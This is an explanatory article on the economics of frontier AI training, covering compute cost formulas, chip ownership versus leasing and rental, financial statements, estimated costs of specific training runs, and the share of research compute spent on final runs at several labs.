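# The economics of training frontier AI models: costs, depreciation and the finances of the largest labs

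## How a frontier model is made and paid for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all are large language models, which are programs that read and write text and computer code and can now carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that develop them, called labs, spend more on computing than on anything else. A lab runs many thousands of specialised chips for months to produce a model, then runs chips again each time a customer uses it. The lab spends the development money before the model earns anything, and by the time revenue arrives, it is normally well into developing its next model, which will cost more.

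Five American companies and a handful of Chinese ones make most of the models at or near the frontier, and they fund them in different ways. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is private and relies on investors and its own sales. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), it had raised about $11 billion of a $20 billion round by 2 December 2026 and had postponed its stock-market listing until 2027. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Based on the share counts in Anthropic (2026), about $79.4 billion of that went to the company, before fees, and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Google and Meta pay for their models from their other businesses, mainly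 advertising, though Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that even Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI construction. xAI, the developer of Grok, is part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. SpaceX's first results as a listed company included $18 billion of capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres), according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). Among the Chinese labs, Alibaba funds its Qwen models from online retail and cloud computing, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot AI raised venture capital, and Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

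### The stages of development

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them in stages, each starting from the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) left by the previous one. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes this sequence for a family of six open-source models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters.

Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its knowledge. The developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. The model predicts each next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the real one more likely. The K2-Horizon developers used web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, and trained some models in the family on about 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion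 tokens of the pretraining data were synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them, so part of the computing cost came before pretraining began.

Many developers now add a shorter stage called mid-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its typical size as 100 billion to 500 billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematics, science and code, and describes it as preparation for the next stage. This preparation can matter a good deal. The guide cites OctoThinker, a study that applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to two base models. Alibaba's Qwen, whose mid-training was dense with worked reasoning, improved strongly, while Meta's Llama, which had no such training, did not improve.

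Post-training turns the result into a product. Developers usually begin by training the model on examples of good answers, and then move to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning is costly for its size because the lab pays to generate the attempts and pays again to train on them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) puts this into a formula for the number of arithmetic operations, C:

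C = 6N(P + M) + 8NR + 6NX

N is the number of parameters, P and M are the numbers of tokens used in pretraining and mid-training, R is the number of tokens the model writes during reinforcement learning, and X is the number of tokens of any mid-training text that the developers mix in again during reinforcement learning. Training on one token takes about six operations per parameter, and writing it takes roughly two more, so R is multiplied by eight. A model of 100 billion parameters that pretrains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and a further trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would add about 13 per cent. The formula covers only the model's own arithmetic, not the computers on which it practises its tasks or any models that grade its attempts.

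It is still an open question how a lab should divide its training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested this by fixing a total budget, stopping pretraining at various points, and spending the remainder on reinforcement learning. At small budgets, almost everything was best spent on pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 per cent to 32 per cent in a model of 20 million parameters. Commercial models are thousands of times larger, so these percentages probably do not apply to them, but the trend gives a lab with a growing budget some reason to shift money towards reinforcement learning.

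That study also needed many training runs to answer a single question, and a lab faces hundreds of such questions about data, settings and model design. It settles them with small trials, and some larger runs fail. The accounting therefore needs two terms. The final training run is the computation that produces the released model, excluding earlier experiments. Research compute is all the computing used to develop models, including final runs, experiments, failed runs and the generation of synthetic data.

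Inference, which means running the finished model to answer users, begins after release. The parameters no longer change, but generating each token of an answer uses chip time. Customers pay per token or by subscription, and many people use a free version. The lab pays for everything up to the release before the new model brings in any revenue, and these costs have grown steeply from one generation to the next. Inference costs begin when the revenue does and rise with it. A lab that already sells a model can put some of that income towards the next one, while a newcomer has to raise the whole amount from investors or a parent company.

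### Owning, leasing and renting chips

All of these stages run on Nvidia's graphics processors, or equivalents such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, housed in data centres with heavy power supplies and cooling. A lab can obtain this equipment in three ways, each recorded differently in its accounts.

A lab that buys its chips pays the full price at the start, records the chips as an asset, and then charges part of their cost against each year's income. That yearly charge is depreciation, and the number of years over which the lab spreads the cost is the asset's useful life. If the lab spreads the cost evenly, $20 billion of chips with a five-year useful life produce a charge of $4 billion a year.

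Leasing gives the lab the use of particular chips or a building for a fixed period while someone else owns them. When the lease begins, US rules require the lab to record both an asset (the right to use the equipment) and a debt (the payments still to come). If the lease covers most of the equipment's working life, it is a finance lease, and the lab records a yearly charge similar to depreciation, plus interest, much as if it had bought the equipment on credit. Leases that cover a smaller part of an asset's life, as many building leases do, normally appear as a single running cost, though the lab still records the debt.

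Leases that have not yet started do not appear on the balance sheet. Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) reported in February that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had hundreds of billions of dollars of such commitments for data centres. Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by 30 June 2026, after spending $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. These unaudited figures come from Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), which took them from the company's S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips itself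 and places them in facilities that other firms run for it. Its leases of equipment from the chip designer Broadcom last five years. Chip leasing has become a large business. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a $500 billion arrangement under which technology companies can lease Nvidia's chips and private capital firms such as Apollo and KKR provide the money.

The remaining option is to rent computing from a cloud company, which owns and runs the machines. The customer is buying a service, so it records the bill as a running cost in the period when it uses the capacity. Neither the machines nor the future payments go on its balance sheet, even if the contract runs for years. Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its shareholders, customers and competitors (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Contract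 terms vary widely. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites an agreement in SpaceX's prospectus to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. Flexible terms tend to cost more. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, and it told investors that this "costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

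Whether a contract is a lease or a rental is partly a matter of judgement. Broadly, it is a lease if the customer controls the use of specific, identifiable equipment or space. The payment companies PayPal and Block both rely on data centres, but PayPal listed them among its leases, while Block put the cost of such facilities under product development, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026).

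### Three financial statements and one invented lab

Companies report their finances in three linked statements, illustrated here with an invented lab called Alder. Alder starts the year with $30 billion in cash from its shareholders and no debts. On 1 January it buys chips for $20 billion, which it expects to use for five years. It trains a model from January to June and sells nothing, then takes in $12 billion from July to December by selling access to the model. It also pays $4 billion for electricity and buildings and $4 billion in salaries, and gives its staff new shares worth $2 billion, all spread evenly over the year.

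| Income statement | $bn | Cash-flow statement | $bn | Balance sheet, 31 December | $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12 | Operating loss | −2 | Cash | 14 |
| Depreciation of chips | −4 | Add back depreciation | +4 | Chips | 16 |
| Electricity and buildings | −4 | Add back pay in shares | +2 | **Total assets** | **30** |
| Salaries | −4 | **Operating cash flow** | **+4** | Debts | 0 |
| Pay in shares | −2 | Purchase of chips | −20 | Shareholders' equity | 30 |
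| **Operating loss** | **−2** | **Change in cash** | **−16** | | |

The income statement subtracts the year's costs from the year's revenue, whether or not cash changed hands. Alder's costs come to $14 billion, so it makes an operating loss of $2 billion. It lost $7 billion in the first half of the year, while it was training, and made a profit of $5 billion in the second, once it had something to sell. A real company then adds or subtracts interest, tax and paper gains or losses on securities to reach its net profit or loss. These items can be far larger than the operating result. Anthropic's operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 became a net loss of $80.7 billion, chiefly because the rising value of its shares forced it to revalue notes it had issued, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

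The cash-flow statement starts from Alder's loss and adds back the two costs that took no cash from the year's operations. Staff received shares instead of money, and Alder's single payment for the chips in January is recorded separately, under investment. Day-to-day operations therefore brought in $4 billion despite the operating loss. Alder's bank balance still fell by $16 billion, which operating cash flow alone does not show.

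The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on one date. Alder has $14 billion in cash and chips now valued at $16 billion. It has no debts, so the $30 billion belongs to the shareholders. US rules generally require companies to record research spending as an expense when it occurs, so the balance sheet does not include the trained model, even though Alder may sell access to it for another year.

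Alder's results also depend on how it obtained its chips. Suppose it could have leased the same chips for five years, or rented the same capacity from a cloud company, for $5 billion a year either way, payable each December.

| How Alder gets its chips | Operating loss, $bn | Operating cash flow, $bn | Cash at year end, $bn | Debt at year end, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys them | 2 | +4 | 14 | 0 |
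| Leases them (finance lease) | 2 | +2.4 | 29 | 16.6 |
| Rents from a cloud company | 3 | −1 | 29 | 0 |

The model, the customers and the revenue are the same in all three rows. Under the lease, about $1.6 billion of the first payment is interest, which reduces operating cash flow but is not included in the operating loss. The remaining $3.4 billion repays debt and counts as a financing cash flow. Under the cloud contract, the full $5 billion is an operating cost, so operating cash flow turns negative, but Alder ends the year with $15 billion more cash than if it had bought the chips. It will need that money because, unlike a buyer, it has to pay for computing again the next year.

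Anthropic also had an operating loss but positive operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026, according to unaudited figures. The half-year and third-quarter figures that Rijo reports add up to an operating loss of about $1.3 billion, while the investment-research firm Sacra puts operating cash flow for the same nine months at $6.6 billion. Non-cash charges explain part of the gap, including $2.0 billion in the third quarter alone for a programme that matches donations.

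## What one training run costs

People quote three different costs for the same final training run. The purchase price is the cost of buying the whole cluster, including the chips, servers, cables, building and power equipment. The used-up cost is the part of that price that the run consumes, plus the electricity. The rental cost is what a cloud company would charge for the same chips for the length of the run. The purchase price of a large cluster is often more than ten times the used-up cost of a run on it, so comparing two models' costs means little unless both figures are of the same kind.

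### Three prices for one run

The used-up cost follows from a short formula:

Used-up cost = cluster price × (length of run ÷ useful life) + electricity

A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips costs $5 billion, or $50,000 per chip with everything included. The lab expects to use it for four years and trains a model on it for 90 days. The run takes up 6.2 per cent of the cluster's life, which accounts for $308 million of its price. Each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, so the cluster draws 140 megawatts and consumes about 302 million kilowatt-hours during the run. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $21 million. Renting the same chips for the run, at $2.50 per chip-hour, would cost $540 million for 216 million chip-hours.

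| Measure | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 100,000 chips × $50,000 | $5 billion |
| Used-up cost | $5 billion × 90 ÷ 1,460, plus $21 million of electricity | about $330 million |
| Rental cost | 216 million chip-hours × $2.50 | $540 million |

These inputs are close to what outside researchers find for real clusters. According to *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the resources going into AI, a typical one-gigawatt data centre cost $38 billion to build and equip as of May 2026. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, such a site would hold about 714,000 chips, at $53,000 each. Epoch AI puts the power draw during training at just under 1.3 kilowatts per chip. It starts from the 700-watt maximum of Nvidia's H100 chip, roughly doubles it to cover the other equipment in the cluster, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and assumes that training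 uses about three-quarters of the peak. It assumes a higher electricity price than the example, between 8 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, but even at 20 cents the example's electricity would cost only $60 million.

Renting the cluster for the run would cost $540 million, compared with $330 million for owning it, because a cloud company's price also covers staff, interest, idle chips and profit. The $330 million includes only the hardware, at $1.43 per chip-hour over four years, and electricity, at 10 cents. A lab that owns its cluster bears most of the other costs too. If its chips stood idle for a fifth of the four years, the purchase price would be spread over fewer working hours, and the hardware part of the run's cost would rise from $308 million to $385 million. Interest at 8 per cent a year on $5 billion would add another $99 million over the 90 days. The four-year life is also an assumption,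 and a three-year life would raise the hardware part from $308 million to $411 million. The $330 million is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full cost.

Researchers have published estimates of all three kinds for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the purchase price of its cluster at $800 million and the used-up cost at $40 million. The rental cost was about $78 million, according to Voronoi's chart of figures from Stanford University's 2024 AI Index.

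The A100, the Nvidia chip that OpenAI used, sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply that price by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network that joins the servers, which brings it to about $30,600 per chip. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that the run used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At $30,600 per chip, that hardware would have cost about $766 million to buy.

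A newcomer that wants to own its machines needs to know the purchase price, because it has to raise that sum before it can start. The used-up cost is the better guide to whether a model pays for itself, since the cluster goes on to train other models or serve customers. For a lab that rents, the rental cost is closest to its actual bill, though large customers usually negotiate discounts from the listed prices. OpenAI was renting in 2024, when it owned very little computing hardware, according to Epoch AI.

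### The first systematic study

Before 2024, most public figures for training costs were isolated guesses. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford made the first systematic set of estimates. It covered 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten trained with the most computing power at the time of its release. They also collected 142 prices for 24 kinds of hardware, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

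Their used-up cost differs slightly from the formula above. Instead of choosing a useful life, they assumed that a chip loses value as newer chips offer more computing for the same money. On the historical rate of improvement, a chip loses about 28 per cent of its value in a year. The cost of a run is then approximately:

Hardware used up = value at the start of the run × fraction of a year × 0.32

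For the $5 billion cluster in the example, a 90-day run on new chips would use up $397 million instead of $308 million. If the chips were already a year old, the cluster would be worth 72 per cent of its original price, and the same run would use up $288 million. This method, unlike a constant yearly charge, makes a run cheaper on older chips.

The used-up cost of these models grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental costs were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year, and so did the purchase price of the clusters. The figures were most uncertain for models trained on Google's TPUs. Google does not sell these chips, so the researchers had to estimate what each chip cost to make. Without those models, the growth rate was higher, at about three times a year.

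They estimated that AI chips made up 44 per cent of the used-up cost of the final run on average, the rest of the servers 29 per cent, the network between servers 17 per cent, and electricity 9 per cent. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), they also estimated the cost of the whole development, including experiments and staff. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of that total, research staff 29 to 49 per cent including their equity, and electricity 2 to 6 per cent. The 49 per cent staff figure, for Gemini Ultra, was probably too high. Google's paper listed 941 contributors, and the researchers had to guess how much time each had spent on the model.

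One projection, starting from GPT-4's $40 million training cost, put the cost of the most expensive publicly announced model at about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted faster growth in April 2024, saying that labs would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

### Did the trend hold?

Since then, the largest training run with a detailed public estimate has been Grok 4's. xAI released the model in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways, by multiplying the chip-hours by an hourly rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 and by adding the cost of electricity to the value the chips lost during the run. Both methods gave the same result, which implies that renting H100s in 2025 cost little more than owning them.

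If training costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year from GPT-4, a run would have cost about $310 million by July 2025, so Grok 4 was well ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, only slightly below Grok 4. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, found that the average cost of training a notable model also climbed steadily between 2022 and 2026, and that several models passed $100 million in 2026.

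In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, adjusted for inflation. As of July 2026 that run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, whereas the 2.4-fold trend would have given about eighteen times. A lab would have to announce by the start of 2027 a model that cost about twice as much as Grok 4 for the forecast of a $1 billion run to come true on time.

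Part of the reason is that labs found a cheaper way to improve their models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very probably used less computing in its final run than GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's simplified example, a lab might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training until late 2024. Once researchers learned to teach models to reason with reinforcement learning, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining up to the same level. OpenAI focused on training a smaller model this way because doing it at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's computing, even though the largest runs were growing much faster.

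Labs were also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations, twice the size of Grok 4's, would need at least 200,000 chips and probably more. He thought OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and it needed most of them to serve customers and run experiments. He did not expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

Both constraints have loosened since. The gains from cheap post-training were bound to shrink as its share of the budget grew, and labs now have far more chips. The 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may well have cost more than Grok 4, but the companies do not publish enough information to tell. The trend of costs growing 2.4 times a year held until mid-2025. The record has been flat since then, which could mean that spending on single runs stopped growing or that outsiders can no longer see the growth,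 and the public estimates are not enough to tell which.

### Why computing grows faster than cost

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Costs are rising more slowly because newer chips provide more computing per dollar.

A lab can put more operations into a training run by using more chips, running them for longer, or using better ones. Doubling the number of chips or days doubles both the computing and the cost, while a better chip raises the computing by more than the cost. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, a lab that spends 3.5 times as much on a run as it did a year earlier gets about 5.2 times as many operations, which is very close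 to the growth rate that Epoch observes.

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most important cause of the growth in training compute since 2018 has probably been the larger number of chips in each cluster, with longer runs and better hardware also contributing. Chips also improve in jumps. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100. A lab that trains just before a new generation arrives gets little of this benefit.

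This improvement affects cost forecasts based on the amount of computing. Grok 4 cost about $1 for every 10¹⁸ operations. At that price, a run of 10²⁷ operations would have cost about $1 billion, but after one more year of improvement at 49 per cent it would cost about $660 million. A lab could therefore double the size of its largest run and still spend well under $1 billion.

Estimates of how fast training costs grow differ mainly because they cover different models and years. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year for AI models of all kinds from 2016, including image generators and game-playing programs. Epoch AI's figure of 3.5 appears in a summary of language models since 2020. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to 2.8 times a year for the largest models. Neither the 2.4 nor the 3.5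 can safely be extended very far. At 3.5 times a year, costs would grow from GPT-4's $40 million to about $4 billion by November 2026, and no public estimate of a single run is close to that. Projections that start from GPT-4 also tend to be too high because it was the most expensive model of its time.

### How uncertain the estimates are

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have stopped disclosing the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the length of training for their largest models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Researchers therefore have to estimate the computing used for training indirectly. They can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, or calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of data. If they know none of these things, they can compare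 the model's test scores with those of models whose computing is known. This method becomes less reliable when labs find ways to get better scores from less computing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

Epoch AI labels each estimate of training computing by how far off it could be. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of three of the true figure, a "likely" one within a factor of ten, and a "speculative" one within a factor of thirty. Estimating costs adds further uncertainty, because the researchers also have to estimate prices. For the used-up cost of a model trained on Nvidia chips, Cottier and colleagues give a 90 per cent range of 0.3 to 4 times their central estimate, which for GPT-4 is $12 million to $160 million. Their figures for purchase prices are more accurate, usually within a factor of two, because they depend on fewer unknowns.

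The method can be tested on two models whose developers published the costs. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B recorded 793.5 hours of training at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The method estimated a rental cost of $1.5 million, 25 per cent too low, and a used-up cost of $700,000, 65 per cent too low. For BLOOM, which a large group of volunteer researchers trained on a French public supercomputer, the final run probably cost about $1.2 million, between the estimated used-up cost of $0.8 million and the estimated rental cost of $2 million. These results are reasonable, but both models are small and well documented, and the estimates are likely to be less accurate for models whose developers disclose less.

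Outside estimates of xAI's training costs vary widely. Tom's Hardware suggested in 2025 that Grok 3 might have cost $1 billion or more, since xAI claimed to have used ten times as many chips as for Grok 2, which had cost an estimated $107 million. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, a larger run, cost about $500 million, but it warns that this estimate rests largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Observers also disagreed about the amount of computing, according to Transformer. Some thought that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ operations, while others put it closer to 10²⁶.

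Estimates of cost growth are more reliable than estimates of any one model's cost, because a method that puts every model at half its true cost still gives the correct ratio between one year and the next. This is why used-up and rental costs can differ by a factor of two and still grow at nearly the same rate. An error that changes over time would distort the growth rate, and the labs' growing secrecy since 2023 is likely to produce one.

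### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released V3, a model comparable to GPT-4o and other leading American models of the time, and gave its training cost as $5.576 million. Many readers took this to be the cost of building a frontier model. For example, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated the claim that V3's training cost was one-fiftieth that of comparable models.

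The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows each step of the calculation. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the amount of text the model can handle at once took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The resulting $5.576 million is therefore a rental cost in the sense used above, and a hypothetical one. All of this work would take just under 57 days on the same cluster.

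The number of chip-hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for the computing that a model of this size needs, and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10 per cent below what DeepSeek reported. Its predicted cost, $2.9 million, was further below DeepSeek's figure because it assumed a lower price per chip-hour. The reported figures for other openly released models are of a similar size. The chip-hours below come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), and the costs assume DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour for every model, although newer chips would rent for more.

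| Model | Developer | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2.79 million (H800) | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | OpenAI | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Swiss universities | about 6 million (H200) | about $12 million |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | MiniMax | 0.26 million (H800) | $0.5 million |

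OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, used fewer chip-hours than DeepSeek-V3. An American lab could evidently also train a model of that size for a few million dollars.

V3 was cheap to train because it needed few operations. It has 671 billion parameters but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, applied to those 37 billion, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining. Grok 4 took about 150 times as many. V3's operations cost more than Grok 4's, at roughly $1.70 for every 10¹⁸ against about $1. DeepSeek also saved time and memory by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process, and by having chips communicate while they calculated.

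The one-to-fifty ratio is much less certain. On the same rental basis, GPT-4 cost $78 million, about fourteen times DeepSeek's figure, and OpenAI trained it more than two years earlier on slower chips. OpenAI has not published the cost of GPT-4o, the closer rival.

DeepSeek said the $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component of a model to find out how much it contributes.) Two of the main features of V3's design were developed for the earlier DeepSeek-V2, so the total does not include the cost of developing them. It also leaves out the cost of developing DeepSeek's R1 series, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning ability. Learning from those models helps to explain why V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, about a fiftieth of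 what MiniMax used on reinforcement learning alone for M1.

The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the machines. The 2,048 chips would have cost $63 million at $30,600 each, the price worked out above for an A100 with its share of the cluster, or $102 million at the example's $50,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of various types from the same generation, and had spent well over $1 billion on servers. The V3 cluster would be about 4 per cent of those chips. The rest were available for experiments, other models, serving users and the fund's own trading, but outsiders do not know how DeepSeek divided them. At OpenAI, final runs accounted for only about a tenth of the computing used for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

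## What developing a model costs beyond the final run

The final run is normally a small part of research compute, which also covers experiments, failed runs and synthetic data. Researchers usually try an idea in a small run first. If it helps, they repeat it at larger sizes, because a change that improves a small model may do nothing for a big one. Trials that prepare for a particular final run are often called derisking runs. Some full-size runs still go wrong, and the lab abandons them or finishes a model it never releases.

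Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count as the final run only the pretraining and post-training that went into a released model. This definition includes the reinforcement learning session that produced the released version but excludes the earlier sessions, in which researchers worked out how to score the attempts and which tasks to set.

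AI agents now use some research compute too, by writing code and running experiments for researchers. The chips do the same arithmetic as when they answer customers, but this use counts as research because it serves development. Anthropic published estimates of its own research compute use in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of the company's research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and safety work about 6 per cent. One week is a small sample, and the AI-driven share is probably rising. At OpenAI, the value of researchers' coding agent use, at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month by early October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

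### How OpenAI used its computing in 2024

The best-known estimate of the final run's share is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. It uses figures from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September, which journalists at The Information and The New York Times saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over 'multiple years'", meaning that OpenAI had charged only part of the research bill to 2024. Epoch AI assumed that the bill was spread over two years, which puts the full amount at $2 billion. It then added training and research together, since outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates them.

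For the final runs, Epoch AI counted the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total. Epoch AI estimated that it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million. GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo, the first reasoning models and various updates bring the total to around $500 million.

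| OpenAI's compute spending, 2024 | $bn | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about 0.5 | 7% |
| Other research compute | about 4.5 | 66% |
| Inference | 1.8 | 26% |

The two-year assumption affects the estimate less than uncertainty about the cost of GPT-4.5 does. If OpenAI had charged the whole research bill to 2024, final runs would have taken 12.5 per cent of research compute instead of 10. If it had spread the bill over four years, they would have taken 7 per cent. At the top of all three ranges, the GPT-4.5 run would have cost $1.2 billion, or about a quarter of research compute, though that combination is unlikely.

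The documents are less reliable because they include projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI checked them against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its widely reported heavy losses, which are consistent with total compute spending of $6 billion or more. The inference figure also presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

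### Two Chinese labs with published accounts

MiniMax and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad) published their spending on research compute for their Hong Kong listings. Because the companies also publish most of their models, Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs and compare it with that spending. Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, and counted a base model only once if the company had also released a fine-tuned version.

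| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

They turned arithmetic operations into dollars with this formula:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

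Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed used for the model's own arithmetic. The H800 can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a pretraining run of 10²⁵ operations at 25 per cent utilisation takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million at $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating text. At 10 per cent utilisation, the same number of operations would cost $56 million. Denain and Wu give a range for reinforcement learning of 5 to 20 per cent in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. The lower range would make reinforcement learning about three times as expensive.

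MiniMax's share is the least certain because about 40 per cent of its estimated final-run spending went on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them.

The periods these totals cover are also doubtful. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, as much as Denain and Wu give for twelve months. It puts Z.ai's at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of the twelve-month total for the previous half-year. If the twelve-month totals are too low, final runs took an even smaller share than the table shows.

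All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, because they involve waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If final runs reached 30 per cent utilisation and everything else 15 per cent, final runs that took a tenth of the money would account for 18 per cent of the operations.

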